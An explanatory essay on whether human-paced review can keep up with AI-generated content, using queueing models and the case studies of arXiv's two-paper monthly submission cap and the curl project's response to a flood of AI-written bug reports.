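# Can human-paced oversight keep up with automated content generation, and does added friction help?

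## How checking falls behind production

Generative AI systems now produce research papers, bug reports, code, court filings, books, images and songs within minutes and at almost no cost per item. Somebody still has to decide whether an item is correct, lawful or worth paying for, and in most institutions this is a person with a fixed number of working hours. Researchers in economics, law and computer science have begun to ask whether such checking can keep up and, where it cannot, whether institutions should deliberately slow submissions, for instance by capping them, charging for them or making people wait.

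Societies correct bad output mainly through review, legal process and the market. In review, a qualified person examines an item before publication, as a journal referee does, or afterwards, as a content moderator does. The speed of review depends on how fast people read, and faster writing has not changed that. Martin Monperrus, who writes on software engineering, says that an AI system drafts fifty research papers in the few hours a careful reader needs to evaluate one.

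Legal process usually starts only after someone has noticed a harm, found out who caused it and complained. The other side then has a right to answer, and a judge or an official has to read both accounts. Some of this delay is deliberate, because a fair hearing must allow time for a defence. Takedown, the removal of published content following a complaint or an order, is quicker than a lawsuit, but a person must still find the item first, and copies may have spread by then.

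Markets correct poor or fraudulent output when buyers, audiences, advertisers and payment rules stop rewarding it. People first have to encounter the output, notice what is wrong with it and take their money or attention elsewhere. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, point out that the first AI products to spread widely were chat, images and short pieces of code, which a user can judge within seconds. As AI takes on longer tasks with higher stakes, they argue, competition starts to favour firms that deploy unverified output, because the firm keeps the gain while others carry much of the risk. This argument rests on an economic model, but if it is right, markets in some settings reward unverified output and are not just slow to correct it.

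### The load constraint

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, reduces the problem of review to one inequality. Let V be the number of items that arrive for checking in a period, L the reviewer time that a proper check of one item takes, and C the reviewer time available in that period. Proper review of everything is possible only if

V × L ≤ C

The left-hand side is the review load and the right-hand side is the review capacity. The constraint is hard to dispute as accounting, but how V, L and C change over time is debatable. Naito calls the constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions, with no measured values for V, L or C.

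Naito splits L into three tasks and doubts that better AI will shrink it. The reviewer first has to work out what kind of statement a passage is (a reported fact, an inference, an opinion or a calculation), then judge it by the standard that fits, then respond, for example by drafting a reasoned rejection or writing a software patch. Greater accuracy reduces only the time spent judging, largely because reviewers who rarely find errors look less hard. A more accurate system also creates more follow-up work when more of its items are accepted.

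Suppose ten reviewers each have 30 hours a week for checking, and a proper check takes half an hour. Together they can check 600 items a week. If 500 items arrive, the team can check them all. If 750 arrive, it has time to check only 80% of them properly. It can leave 150 unchecked, give every item 24 minutes instead of 30, or hold the 150 as a backlog, which only works if a quieter week follows.

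More errors then get through, and the institution may not notice. Suppose one item in ten is faulty and a proper check catches four faults in five. At 500 items a week, all of them checked, the team catches 40 faults and misses 10. At 750 items, with 600 checked, it catches 48 and misses 27. An annual report that counted only the faults caught would show an improvement. In Naito's general form, if V is the number of items, p the share that are faulty and d the chance that review detects a fault, the institution sees and adjusts to V × p × d errors, while V × p × (1 − d) go undetected.

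Reviewers under pressure also skip items selectively. In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) work out what a sensible reviewer of AI drafts does when time is short. Every minute spent on one draft delays all the drafts behind it, so the reviewer passes any draft whose apparent risk of error is below a threshold without checking it. That threshold equals the loss from delay divided by the product of the effectiveness of review and the loss from an error that escapes. A longer queue increases the loss from delay, which raises the threshold and shortens the checks on the remaining drafts. In one illustrative calibration, a shift towards riskier drafts raises the threshold from about 11% to about 33%, so a draft with a 20% chance of containing an error is checked before the shift but not after it.

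Some evidence suggests that checks can become less thorough even when their number keeps up with production. *Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) reports that ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, has maintained about four reviews per paper since 2021. But reviews have become shorter since their length peaked in 2022, and reviewers report less confidence in them. Counting reviews per paper would miss both changes. Length and self-rated confidence are weak measures of quality, however, and the figures do not identify a cause.

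### Waiting

Trouble starts before load reaches capacity. Items arrive unevenly and some take longer than others, so even a team with hours to spare sometimes has a queue. Bartolucci and Vivo use a standard result from queueing theory for the average wait before anyone starts on an item. Write ρ for utilisation, which is load divided by capacity. The wait is then

ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × the team's average time per item

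where c measures how much checking times vary (their standard deviation divided by their mean). The first factor is the one that runs away. With 500 items a week in the example, ρ is 83% and the factor is 5. With 570 items ρ is 95% and the factor is 19, and with 588 items ρ is 98% and the factor is 49. The last step takes only 18 more items a week and more than doubles the wait.

How bad that is depends on who shares the queue. The formula treats the team as a single unit, so ten people working in parallel, who each take thirty minutes per item, count as one unit that finishes an item every three minutes. The waits below are in working hours, with c set to 1.

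| Utilisation | ρ/(1 − ρ) | Average wait, ten reviewers sharing one queue | Average wait, one specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83% | 5 | 15 minutes | 2.5 hours |
| 95% | 19 | 57 minutes | 9.5 hours |
| 98% | 49 | about 2.5 hours | 24.5 hours |

Waits stay short in a large pool of interchangeable reviewers until the workload is close to capacity, but an item sent to a specialist with 30 hours a week waits for most of the week at 98% of capacity. Bartolucci and Vivo note that the scarce people are usually only part of the team, such as senior reviewers or the few experts who handle escalations. Their model also counts the work that comes back when an error gets past review and needs repair.

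Once load equals or exceeds capacity, the wait has no upper limit. If a team can check 600 items a week and 650 arrive, the backlog grows by 50 a week. After a year it holds 2,600 items, more than four weeks of work for the whole team.

### Level and growth

If the checking load starts at 250 hours a week and grows by 30% a year, it will pass a fixed capacity of 300 hours a week after ln(300/250)/ln(1.3) ≈ 0.7 years, or a little over eight months.

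Hiring more reviewers only postpones the crossing. Doubling the staff to twenty delays it by ln(2)/ln(1.3), or 2.6 years, and doubling again to forty adds another 2.6. Adding two reviewers every year, starting from ten, moves the crossing from eight months to just under two years. If the load kept growing at the same rate for a decade, it would occupy about 115 reviewers. Even a permanent 95% cut in the load would delay the crossing by only 11.4 years.

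Naito proves the general result that, with fixed capacity, load exceeds capacity after ln(s)/ln(1 + g) years, where s is the initial ratio of capacity to load and g is the yearly growth rate of load. Anything that changes the level of capacity or load (more staff, better tools, a one-off drop in submissions) affects this time through ln(s), so each doubling of s adds the same few years. Because the growth rate is in the denominator, halving it from 30% to 15% multiplies the remaining time by about 1.9, however long that time is. If growth falls to zero, load never reaches capacity.

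Load is the number of submissions times the time each takes to review, so it can still grow when an institution freezes the number of submissions. If review time per submission then rises 10% a year, say because authors pack more into the few they are allowed, the ten reviewers in the example still run out of hours in just under two years.

Much depends on whether load compounds. Naito reports that mathematics submissions to arXiv, a server for research papers that have not yet passed peer review, were 33.5% higher in January to August 2026 than a year earlier, so 30% growth in a single year is realistic. But Naito also cites research on more than two million preprints in which authors who adopted language models raised their output by between 23.7% and 89.3%, and those are one-time increases. Spread over a few years of adoption, they might amount to growth of 10% to 27% a year, a range Naito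 calls plausible but not established. If output then levels off, a matching one-time increase in staff would be enough to handle it, and the case for holding submissions back would be much weaker. Growth of 30% a year for a decade is a strong assumption, but two or three years of it would be more than enough to overwhelm the team in the example, and institutions often need that long to find and train reviewers.

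The capacity to review work may also shrink. Gan argues that people learn to judge work by doing it, so automating junior tasks would leave fewer experienced evaluators when today's juniors would have become senior. This prediction is untested. Naito observes that legal mandates for human oversight, such as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, set out what reviewers must do but not how reviewing capacity will keep pace with production.

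### Letting AI do the checking

All this assumes that the checkers are people. Monperrus rejects that assumption. His rule is "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker", and he concludes that AI should review what AI writes. He argues that people who are mandatory reviewers burn out, cut corners and end up rubber-stamping. The mathematics partly supports him. If checking capacity grows by the same percentage each year as load, load never overtakes it, and software capacity can grow that fast but a trained workforce cannot.

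In Gan's model, let m be the share of checking that a machine can do at any volume. The share of output that gets checked is then m + (1 − m) × C/(V × L), up to a maximum of one. If m is 0.2 and staff can cover half of the human load, 60% of output gets checked. If volume then doubles, the share falls to 40%. If m is 1, all output gets checked at any volume. Fields where a formal test can settle whether an answer is right are already close to this, so Naito leaves them out of the argument.

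Naito argues that a checker that is itself a probabilistic system also needs checking. If the person accountable for errors approves work because an unverified checker passed it, they certify something nobody has reviewed. Having another AI verify the checker only defers the problem until it reaches a human. Catalini and colleagues add that AI systems tend to share blind spots, so one system's approval of another's work creates false confidence. Harmful approvals can also increase even when checking becomes more accurate. In one of Naito's examples, AI triples the number of applications to an agency while better screening halves its error rate, and harmful approvals still rise by half.

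The reply seems right about accountability but proves less than it may appear to. An accountable person can test a checker on a sample instead of re-reading every item, and the sample she needs does not grow with the volume, though it can be large. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in a thousand of the items a checker passes are faulty, reviewers would have to examine about 3,000 of them and find no fault, which would take the ten-person team five weeks. They would have to repeat the test whenever the checker changed or submitters learned to tailor their work to it. The disagreement therefore depends on how stable the checker's errors are, how hard people try to fool it, and who bears the harm when it fails, all of which vary by field. Preprint servers, software projects, patent offices, courts and streaming services provide evidence on both the objection and the reply.

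### Friction

If the capacity to check content cannot grow as fast as the volume of content, the remaining option is to reduce or slow what comes in. The legal scholars Frischmann and Benesch (2023) write in *Friction-in-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction* that "Friction is resistance. It slows things down." They distinguish friction in general, which includes a fallen branch on the road, from friction designed for a purpose, such as a speed bump. For content, designed friction means deliberately requiring time, money, effort or identity checks to produce, submit or spread it. Such measures fall into five kinds.

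- Caps limit how much gets in. The commonest is a rate limit, which restricts how many items one person or account may submit or send in a given period.
- Prices and removed rewards change what a submission is worth to the person making it. A fee or a deposit raises the cost, and ending a cash reward lowers the return. Either way the measure deters only those submissions that are worth less than they cost, so it thins out speculative bulk and leaves well-funded submitters largely alone.
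- Identity or endorsement checks establish who is submitting, or require someone already trusted to vouch for them. The CAPTCHA, the small puzzle that asks a website's visitor to prove they are human, is a crude relative, and Naito notes that machines now widely get past it.
- Prompts interrupt people with a warning or a question and leave the decision to them. The interruption matters: Frischmann and Benesch cite security research in which a passive change of colour in a web browser could fail to protect users, while a warning that stopped them and demanded a choice did help.
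- Delays put time between making something and its taking effect. A social media post may appear only after a pause, or a developer may choose staged release, which makes an AI model available in steps so that its effects can be checked between them.

Friction also affects bystanders. Speed bumps slow ambulances, and CAPTCHAs can shut out people with visual or cognitive disabilities. To compare measures, Frischmann and Benesch propose asking what type of friction each one creates, how it affects the people who encounter it, how its design produces that effect, what purpose it serves, when it applies and who governs it.

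Kinds of friction also differ in how they affect reviewers' load. A cap on an institution's total intake stops the load from growing, but submissions above the cap have to queue or be refused. A limit per person holds volume down only while the number of people submitting stays roughly constant. A fee produces a one-off drop, and it also sets a minimum cost per item, so further falls in the cost of writing one matter less. Prompts reach people but have no effect on scripts. A delay reduces load only if some submitters give up or somebody uses the time to check. Institutions often need to combine these measures because, without an identity check, a submitter can get round a limit per account by opening more accounts.

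## arXiv's limit of two papers a month

arXiv opened in 1991 and holds about three million preprints, mostly in physics, mathematics and computer science. Every submission first goes through moderation by volunteers who hold the highest degree in their field. They check that a paper is original research of interest to that field, that its authors prepared it carefully and that it is in the right category. They can also turn down plagiarised or falsified work. They do not referee the paper, and they send its authors no comments.

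Moderation is a lighter check than peer review, but every paper needs it. According to Xataka's *El mayor repositorio científico del mundo ha colapsado tras recibir 40.000 pre-prints* (2026), the astronomer Ralph Wijers, one of arXiv's senior editorial figures until his death in the summer of 2026, described a four-page submission with fifty subsections, some of them empty. A moderator can reject such a paper at a glance but still has to look at it. In September 2026, about 1,345 papers arrived each day. Xataka reports that arXiv has between 150 and 300 moderators, so each would have to check an average of between four and nine papers a day, including weekends.

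arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv's announcement of its new limit. The first doubling took eight years and the second took two, so annual growth went from about 10% to about 40%. Comparing single months probably overstates the recent trend. Xataka gives a total of 270,685 submissions for the first nine months of 2026, which is 30% more than in the same months of 2025. From January to August the monthly average was about 28,800, and September was 40% above that.

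Growth also varies widely between fields. Submissions to cs.AI, the artificial intelligence category, rose more than sixfold in two years (The Insider, 2026). In theoretical particle physics they rose 13% in one year, from 544 in January 2025 to 617 in January 2026, according to Woit (2026) in *Looks Like it is Happening…*. Woit initially found that they had nearly doubled, but he recounted by original submission date after a reader pointed out that his search might be counting papers by the date of their latest revision.

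September's submissions also led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, or about 22 for every 100 papers. This may understate the work, because arXiv's monthly counts seem to leave out rejected papers, which moderators also had to read. On its statistics page, *Monthly Submissions* (2026), the total number of submissions equals the number of papers available to read, apart from 2,431 articles that arXiv migrated from elsewhere. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that rejection rates have climbed. The number of papers held back for a closer look has climbed faster.

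### Earlier restrictions

arXiv tightened its rules several times in the year before it introduced the cap. In October 2025 it began to require that computer-science surveys and position papers (papers that argue for a view) pass peer review elsewhere first. Gault (2026), a reporter at 404 Media, writes that arXiv blamed low-effort articles written by language models. Formally the rule was not new. arXiv had never listed these papers among the types it accepts, The Decoder notes, but moderators had let them in at their discretion. The change saves moderators a judgement about each paper and leaves that judgement to journals and conferences, whose referees are also short of time.

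Another rule requires authors to supply an English version of their paper. Wijers told Physics Today that moderators cannot judge a paper in a language they do not read. The rule moves the work of translation from the moderator to the author, who is best placed to do it. But more than 45 readers objected on arXiv's blog within weeks.

Since January 2026, arXiv has required new authors to get a personal endorsement from an established author. Before that, an academic email address was enough. The new requirement makes it harder to open accounts in bulk, but once endorsed, an author can submit many papers without getting another endorsement.

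The harshest measure, introduced in May 2026, is a one-year ban for authors whose paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check what a language model wrote. Invented references count as evidence, as do leftover chatbot remarks, such as a note telling the author to fill in the real numbers. Thomas Dietterich, who then chaired arXiv's computing section, said that after the ban, authors would have to get each paper accepted at a peer-reviewed venue before posting it. Sigurðsson describes a milder practice, in which arXiv asks this of some authors and usually lifts the condition after three papers.

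A ban also takes up reviewers' time. A moderator has to flag the paper, a section chair has to confirm the evidence independently, and the author may appeal, according to ETV Bharat (2026). Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, raised this problem in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), citing an estimate that thousands of manuscripts with invented references will appear on arXiv every year. Staff will have to judge thousands of cases and answer the appeals if arXiv pursues them all, but authors have little reason to worry if it pursues only a few.

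The ban also applies only to authors who leave proof of carelessness in the text, and a submitter can remove that proof by running the reference list through a checking tool, without making the paper any better. Sigurðsson expects this sort of adjustment. He says tools for catching bad papers exist, but testing and deploying them takes a lot of work, and they soon go out of date as AI changes and users react.

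Submissions kept rising despite these rules. They passed 30,000 a month for the first time in March 2026, two months after the endorsement rule, and 40,000 in September, four months after the ban. They might have risen faster without the rules, and moderators may have had fewer hopeless papers to deal with, but we can't tell either from the monthly totals.

### How the cap works

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each submitter to two new papers per calendar month. A limit of three papers under consideration at once has applied to each submitter since 2024. Moderators could already restrict people who submitted far too much, but only case by case.

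A paper counts only toward the monthly limit of the person who uploads it, however many authors it has. Rejected papers count because moderators spent time on them, but papers that the submitter withdraws before publication do not. A paper still waiting from the previous month does not count toward the new month's limit. Revisions of papers already on the site have a separate limit of one a week, which starts after the fifth version.

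arXiv presents the cap as a temporary measure. Before AI, Boboris explains, there was a practical limit to how many papers a person could write, and moderators only had to deal with the few submitters far above it. Nobody now knows where that limit lies. Boboris calls the cap a "stopgap" that gives arXiv time to improve its moderation and to work out what good practice looks like for authors who use AI.

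Dietterich, who now chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, also makes a fairness argument. In a statement quoted by Gault, he says that a fairly small share of authors submit many weak papers and take up far more than their share of moderators' time. Other people's papers can wait days or weeks as a result. This fits the queueing argument in the previous section and means arXiv could help most authors by reducing the load from a small group, even if total submissions barely changed.

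A limit of two papers a month allows 24 a year, which is generous for most people. Someone who used to upload four papers a year would still upload fewer than eight after an 89% rise in output, the top of the range that Naito cites. If arXiv's growth comes mainly from very many people each writing a little more, the cap will do little to slow it.

### The first month

arXiv received 42,152 submissions in October, the first month under the cap, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was a new record and 4% more than in September. October has an extra day, so the daily average rose by only 1%. Growth of 40% a year comes to nearly 3% a month, and ordinary swings between months are far larger than the gap between these numbers. October therefore cannot show whether growth slowed slightly. It does show that submissions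 did not fall back to the levels of early 2026.

That is still disappointing for anyone who hoped the cap would reduce the total. If anything, the first month should overstate a cap's effect. Someone with four papers ready on 1 October had to hold two until November, so papers that were only delayed should have lowered October's total. A rush to beat the deadline probably did not distort the comparison, because arXiv announced the cap on the day it took effect.

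The simplest explanation is that few papers came from people who exceeded the limit. As a hypothetical example, if 1,000 of September's submitters uploaded five papers each and nobody else uploaded more than two, the cap would remove 3,000 papers a month, or 7% of the total. Like any one-off reduction, this would have only a temporary effect, because growth of 40% a year would replace those papers in less than three months.

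The cap could reduce moderators' work by considerably more. Suppose each of the 5,000 papers from heavy submitters took four times as long to handle as an ordinary paper, because moderators had to hold it, consult a colleague or answer a complaint. The same cap would then reduce the review load by 22%, and growth would take almost nine months to cancel the gain. Submissions would still fall by only 7% at first, so a count of papers would not reflect most of the benefit. A count that excluded rejected papers, as arXiv's published counts appear to, would reflect even less of it, because the cap probably discourages those papers most.

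Submitters may also have got round the limit. A lab with five members who each have an account can upload ten papers a month by taking turns. An astrophysicist who blogs as telescoper (2026) predicted the day after the announcement that large collaborations would do this. They would break no rule, since arXiv advises co-authors to coordinate who submits. But a paper takes just as long to moderate when a different co-author submits it.

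The number of submitters may also have grown. If everyone kept to the limit, October's papers came from at least 21,076 different accounts. October may also be a busy month for research papers, in which case the total could have been much higher without the cap. Comparing it with October in earlier years would help test this, though less than usual because the growth is so fast and so recent.

arXiv must already hold most of the data needed to separate these explanations.

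| Measure | If the cap reduces the load | If submitters get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Papers per submitter | Heavy submitters drop to two a month and their co-authors upload no more than before | Co-authors who rarely uploaded papers begin to do so |
| Support tickets per 100 papers | Fall below September's 22 | Stay about the same |
| Time from submission to publication | Shortens, especially in cs.AI | Stays the same or lengthens |
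| Rejected and held papers | Fall faster than total submissions | Keep climbing |

Moderation delay matters most because it is the harm Dietterich describes. But a shorter delay alone would not prove that the cap worked, since arXiv is also trying to improve its moderation tools. The cap also took effect in every field at once, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. The best available test is probably to check whether the people who uploaded more than two papers a month before October, together with their co-authors, now submit fewer papers as a group.

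### Objections to the cap

After the announcement, some researchers praised arXiv for putting quality before quantity, while others worried about the effect on science (Times Higher Education, 2026). When the October figures came out, prolific authors told the same publication that their output could be explained. That is plausible, and an upload count does not distinguish a spammer from an unusually productive researcher or from the one person in a lab who submits everybody's papers.

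Avasthi (2026), an advocate of open science, makes the most detailed case against the cap, in a post she says she drafted with the help of an AI system. She argues that if a small share of authors causes the trouble, arXiv should act against them rather than restrict everyone, including people in fields where submissions have grown much less than in cs.AI. Her examples are a lab with three papers ready after two years of work and a student who wants to post thesis chapters. She reports that arXiv advises authors with deadlines to plan carefully.

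A uniform rule makes sense because software can apply it with almost no work from moderators. Deciding who belongs to the troublesome minority takes judgement, which is scarce and which the cap is supposed to protect. The ban shows how quickly such judgements add up. Still, arXiv could spare many honest authors without giving moderators more work, for instance by letting the limit rise with the number of papers an author has had accepted. This would help the established lab, though it might not help the student with thesis chapters.

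Avasthi also objects that the cap fails to constrain paper mills (businesses that produce papers for sale), because they can rotate submitters as easily as honest labs can. This is partly right, but the endorsement rule makes rotation harder for a mill, since every new account needs an established author to vouch for it, whereas members of a working lab often have accounts already. The two measures therefore work better together than either would alone. But if a mill's customers include established authors, it can use their accounts, and then neither measure hinders it much.

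Counting papers against every author instead of only the uploader would close this gap but create other problems. Two papers from a physics collaboration with thousands of members would use up every member's monthly allowance. People could also use up a stranger's allowance by adding the stranger's name to a paper. Sigurðsson says arXiv has had several cases in which members posted without their collaboration's clearance or outsiders added a collaboration to a paper without telling it. For the one-year ban, arXiv does start from the whole author list, except with very large teams, where it relies on the collaboration to find and discipline the person responsible.

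Avasthi also objects that rejected papers count toward the limit. A moderator's doubtful decision can use up half an author's allowance for the month, so she expects people to hold back unusual or unfinished work. She thinks that would defeat the purpose of a preprint server, where authors should be able to share a negative result or a small improvement in method long before they have a polished paper. arXiv replies that rejected papers take up moderators' time too, and it asks authors for work that is "complete, polished, and ready to be shared." Better moderation tools would not resolve this disagreement, because the two sides want different things from arXiv. In practice the penalty affects only people who submit often, since an author who uploads one paper every few months would not need the lost submission.

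Avasthi's larger objection is that arXiv has tied the pace of published science to the hours its volunteers can spare. She wants software to do much more of the checking, such as testing whether statistics follow from the deposited data. Papers with data, code and version histories could go through quickly while others waited for a closer look. This suits experimental and computational work better than mathematics, where the paper itself may be almost the only record of a proof.

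arXiv already uses software to flag suspect papers, and its experience suggests that flagging alone does not relieve moderators. Each flagged paper goes to a person, and held papers have increased faster than rejections. Software would save moderators' time only if arXiv let it clear some papers, or reject them, without anyone looking. That would require the repeated testing that Sigurðsson says is holding arXiv back, and the cap is meant to provide time for it. arXiv has promised to monitor the cap and adjust it but, as Avasthi points out, has given no criteria for lifting it.

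## How curl dealt with a flood of AI-written bug reports

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with a library that other software can build in. Phones, cars, televisions and servers use it, and its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that there are up to 30 billion installations, according to Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, a report on a talk Stenberg gave that February. The security team has seven members, whom Stenberg (2026) names in his slides. An arXiv moderator can reject a bad paper at a glance, but these seven people have to find out whether a claim about some 180,000 lines of code is true.

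A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who find security flaws. curl opened one in April 2019 on HackerOne, a platform that receives such reports, and at first offered up to $2,000 per flaw, as Stenberg (2019) announced in *the curl hackerone bug bounty*. Rewards later ranged from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. Stenberg (2026) writes in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that the programme had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities by the time it closed. An outside project, the Internet Bug Bounty, funded the rewards, so curl itself mainly contributed its developers' time.

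For most of those years a reporter had to work hard to find anything worth sending. Now anyone can ask a chatbot to find a security problem and make it sound alarming. Refuting the claim takes far longer, because a developer has to trace it through the code and try to reproduce it. In May 2025 someone reported a "novel exploit" in the way curl handles HTTP/3, a web protocol, and attached a demonstration and output from a debugging tool. The function named in the report did not exist, and the debugging session was fake. Stenberg told his audience that he had wasted far too much time on it.

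Before 2025, more than 15% of reports described real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%. Stenberg said in his talk that one in six reports used to be real, and now one in 20 or 30 is. At those rates, the team used to work through five wrong reports for every real one and now works through 19 to 29.

### Attempts to deter false reports

Stenberg first added a question to the submission form that required reporters to say whether they had used AI. Three or four said they had, and then people stopped admitting it. Reporters lost nothing by lying, and admitting AI use could only make the team more suspicious.

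He then tried banning people who sent AI-written reports, but they could open a new account the next day. Public ridicule helped somewhat but did not end the problem. It deters people who have a reputation to protect, and people with day-old accounts have little.

To discourage people from sending in guesses for money, curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. Even a one-in-thirty chance of the smallest reward is worth about $17, which is good pay for a few minutes with a chatbot. An invented report has a much lower chance than that, but Stenberg thinks many senders sincerely believe what the chatbot told them.

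He rejected charging reporters a fee. Collecting small sums from many countries takes work, refunds and complaints would add more, and a fee would deter some people with real findings. A reader of Brockmeier's article suggested a wager instead, in which a reporter pays $10 and receives $20 if the report proves real. Reporters would then expect to at least break even only if they thought the report was at least 50% likely to be right. That would discourage guessing, but even in good years only about one report in six was a confirmed vulnerability, so a typical honest reporter would have lost an average of nearly $7 per report.

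There were already reasons to doubt that the bounty explained the flood. According to HackerOne, reports to curl had risen sharply over the previous four quarters, while reports to other open-source programmes that paid bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, had stayed flat or fallen slightly. A member of Stenberg's audience also said their project, which had never paid for reports, had seen a 600% increase. Stenberg suspected that money was a large part of the explanation but said it was still an open question why curl suffered more than others.

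### After the payments stopped

The early signs conflicted. On 4 February Stenberg posted that ending the bounty might not make much difference. Three weeks later Stenberg (2026) reported in *curl security moves again* that the inflow of reports had "dried out substantially". But curl had moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, which hosts its code, when it ended the payments, and he thought some people might not yet have found the new address. GitHub also lacked features the team needed, such as a way to publish invalid reports and mark them as such. On 1 March curl went back to HackerOne, still without rewards.

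Reports then came back in greater numbers than ever, but most were accurate. In his April post *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that false AI reports were no longer a problem and that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. daily.dev's summary of the post, also titled *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), puts the share of reports confirmed at 15% to 16%, about the same as before the flood.

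| Period | Where reports went | Number of reports | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | HackerOne, with rewards | About one every four or five days | Over 15% in the years before 2025 |
| 2025 | HackerOne, with rewards | About one every two days | Under 5% |
| February 2026 | GitHub, no rewards | Far fewer | No figure |
| March to June 2026 | HackerOne, no rewards | More than one a day by late May | About 15% in April |
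| July 2026 | Closed | One stray email | None assessed |
| Mid-October 2026 | HackerOne, no rewards | About ten a day for several days | No figure |
| Third week of November 2026 | Mainly public pages on GitHub | Eight in the week | None |

The table's numbers for 2024 and 2025 are derived from a comparison in *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026). Stenberg wrote that in late May reports were arriving at more than one a day, double the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate.

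Better tools explain the change in quality more convincingly than the end of the bounty does. Stenberg credits the tools in Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*. He points out that HackerOne had changed almost nothing and that many other projects, including some that do not use HackerOne, saw the same shift. The maintainers of three other widely used projects, glibc, Vim and Node.js, backed him up. Ending the payments may have deterred some people who were guessing for money, but it cannot account for an improvement across so many projects.

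Ending the payments did not hold down the volume either. By mid-March, no reporter had questioned the missing reward, according to Stenberg's newsletter (*Daniel's week*, 13 March 2026). Reporters could also gain publicity, which remains available when a project stops paying. Companies that sell AI security tools advertise the flaws they find, and one of them, AISLE (2026), issued a press release about its share of the vulnerabilities fixed in a single curl release.

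### The work that accurate reports create

If the team received about 15 reports a month in 2025 and fewer than 5% were real, it confirmed less than one vulnerability a month. At 30 reports a month, with 15% of them real, it confirms four or five, at least six times as many.

For each of these, the team has to judge how serious the flaw is, write a patch, work out which versions contain it, write a public advisory and discuss all of this with the reporter. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, says that assessing a single report takes from hours to days, and that better reports take longer. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the average report took two hours in 2025, when the team could reject a report because it cited a function that didn't exist, and takes six hours now. Then 15 reports a month took 30 hours, and 30 reports a month take 180. At ten reports a day,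 the seven team members would each have to spend more than eight hours a day on them.

In May, Stenberg was spending almost all his working days on the reports. He usually works 50 hours a week but was now working longer than ever, and his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time. The AI-written reports were also very long. In a good one, he says, a person briefly explains the problem before the AI-written account begins.

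The team cannot ignore minor findings. Security flaws receive an entry in CVE, a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and the curl team is authorised to issue entries for its own code. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that if the team refuses an entry for a real flaw, the reporter can appeal and someone else will issue it. Some developers also sell support for curl under contracts that oblige them to keep it secure.

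The curl team adopted a stricter standard for calling something a vulnerability. Many AI reports describe odd combinations of options that nobody is likely to use, and the team now classes more of these as ordinary bugs. This saves the work of an advisory and spares curl's users an alert, but the team still has to assess each report first. In the similar model by Bartolucci and Vivo, busy reviewers let more risk through without that assessment. The new standard also means that the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities in late 2026 is not strictly comparable with earlier shares.

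### A month's pause and a move into the open

In June the curl project announced that it would accept no vulnerability reports from 1 July until 3 August. It exempted customers with paid support contracts and postponed the next release by two weeks to leave time for any backlog (Stenberg, 2026, *curl summer of bliss*).

Stenberg (2026) writes in *What the bliss taught us* that within days the maintainers felt relieved and returned to new features, documentation and proposed changes that had been waiting. The CVE programme had warned that curl must answer some critical reports within 72 hours, but no emergency arose and nobody needed to invoke the rule. No company bought a support contract to get round the pause. Several other open-source projects also took time off.

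Whether users were less safe during the pause is harder to establish. Stenberg said in August that he did not yet know but would be surprised if they were. An attacker who had found a flaw in July would have had no reason to announce it, so a month without known attacks is weak evidence that users were safe. The pause also didn't stop people from finding flaws. At one report a day, it would have postponed about 33 reports, though some reporters may have given up or found the same flaws as each other. Stenberg also belongs to security teams at other projects, which took no break and kept receiving reports at about the same rate.

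In October curl received about ten new reports a day for several days, according to *Daniel's week* of 24 October 2026. In response, the team has asked people since 26 October to post flaws of low or medium severity publicly on GitHub, and only the more serious ones stay private. Over 90% of submissions in recent years fell below the threshold for privacy. Anyone can comment on whether a public report is real and how serious it is, as Stenberg explains in *Scrutinize our assessments*. Public reports give attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw before users have the fix, which Stenberg regrets but considers acceptable for minor problems.

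Unlike most friction, handling reports in public is meant to increase the capacity to deal with them. Stenberg acknowledges that each report takes as much work as before, but public handling seems to have brought in help. By late November, curl had merged code from more than 200 people in 2026, a record, and volunteers were picking up publicly listed bugs and proposing fixes, according to *Daniel's week* of 21 November 2026. Many of these volunteers also use AI, and Stenberg now spends more of his own time reviewing what they send.

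curl had already limited those contributions in October by allowing each person only two open pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code. In January he had said that pull requests were not a problem, since about 200 automated tests screened them before a person looked. By October there were many more AI-assisted ones, and some contributors did not seem to understand the changes they were proposing. Unlike arXiv's monthly cap, this limit adjusts to the speed of review. If a change takes three days to settle, a contributor can submit about 20 a month, and if it takes a month, only two. But the total still grows with the number of contributors, and that number is at a record.

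It is too early to say whether the new arrangements have reduced the load. The eight reports in the third week of November were far fewer than in October, but weekly numbers vary widely. In early December another 25 findings arrived from one AI scanner, and the team postponed them until after its next release, according to *Daniel's week* of 5 December 2026. Stenberg added that reports had become harder to count now that most went straight to GitHub.

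### What a blunter barrier would have cost

On 15 September 2026, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic used the company's new scanning tool to find a flaw in curl. In rare conditions, a malicious server could run its own code on the machine of someone uploading a file to it. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that this was only the third flaw curl had rated as high severity since 2021, though he thinks a successful attack is unlikely and a crash is more probable. The team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. If the report had arrived on 1 July, it would have waited until August.

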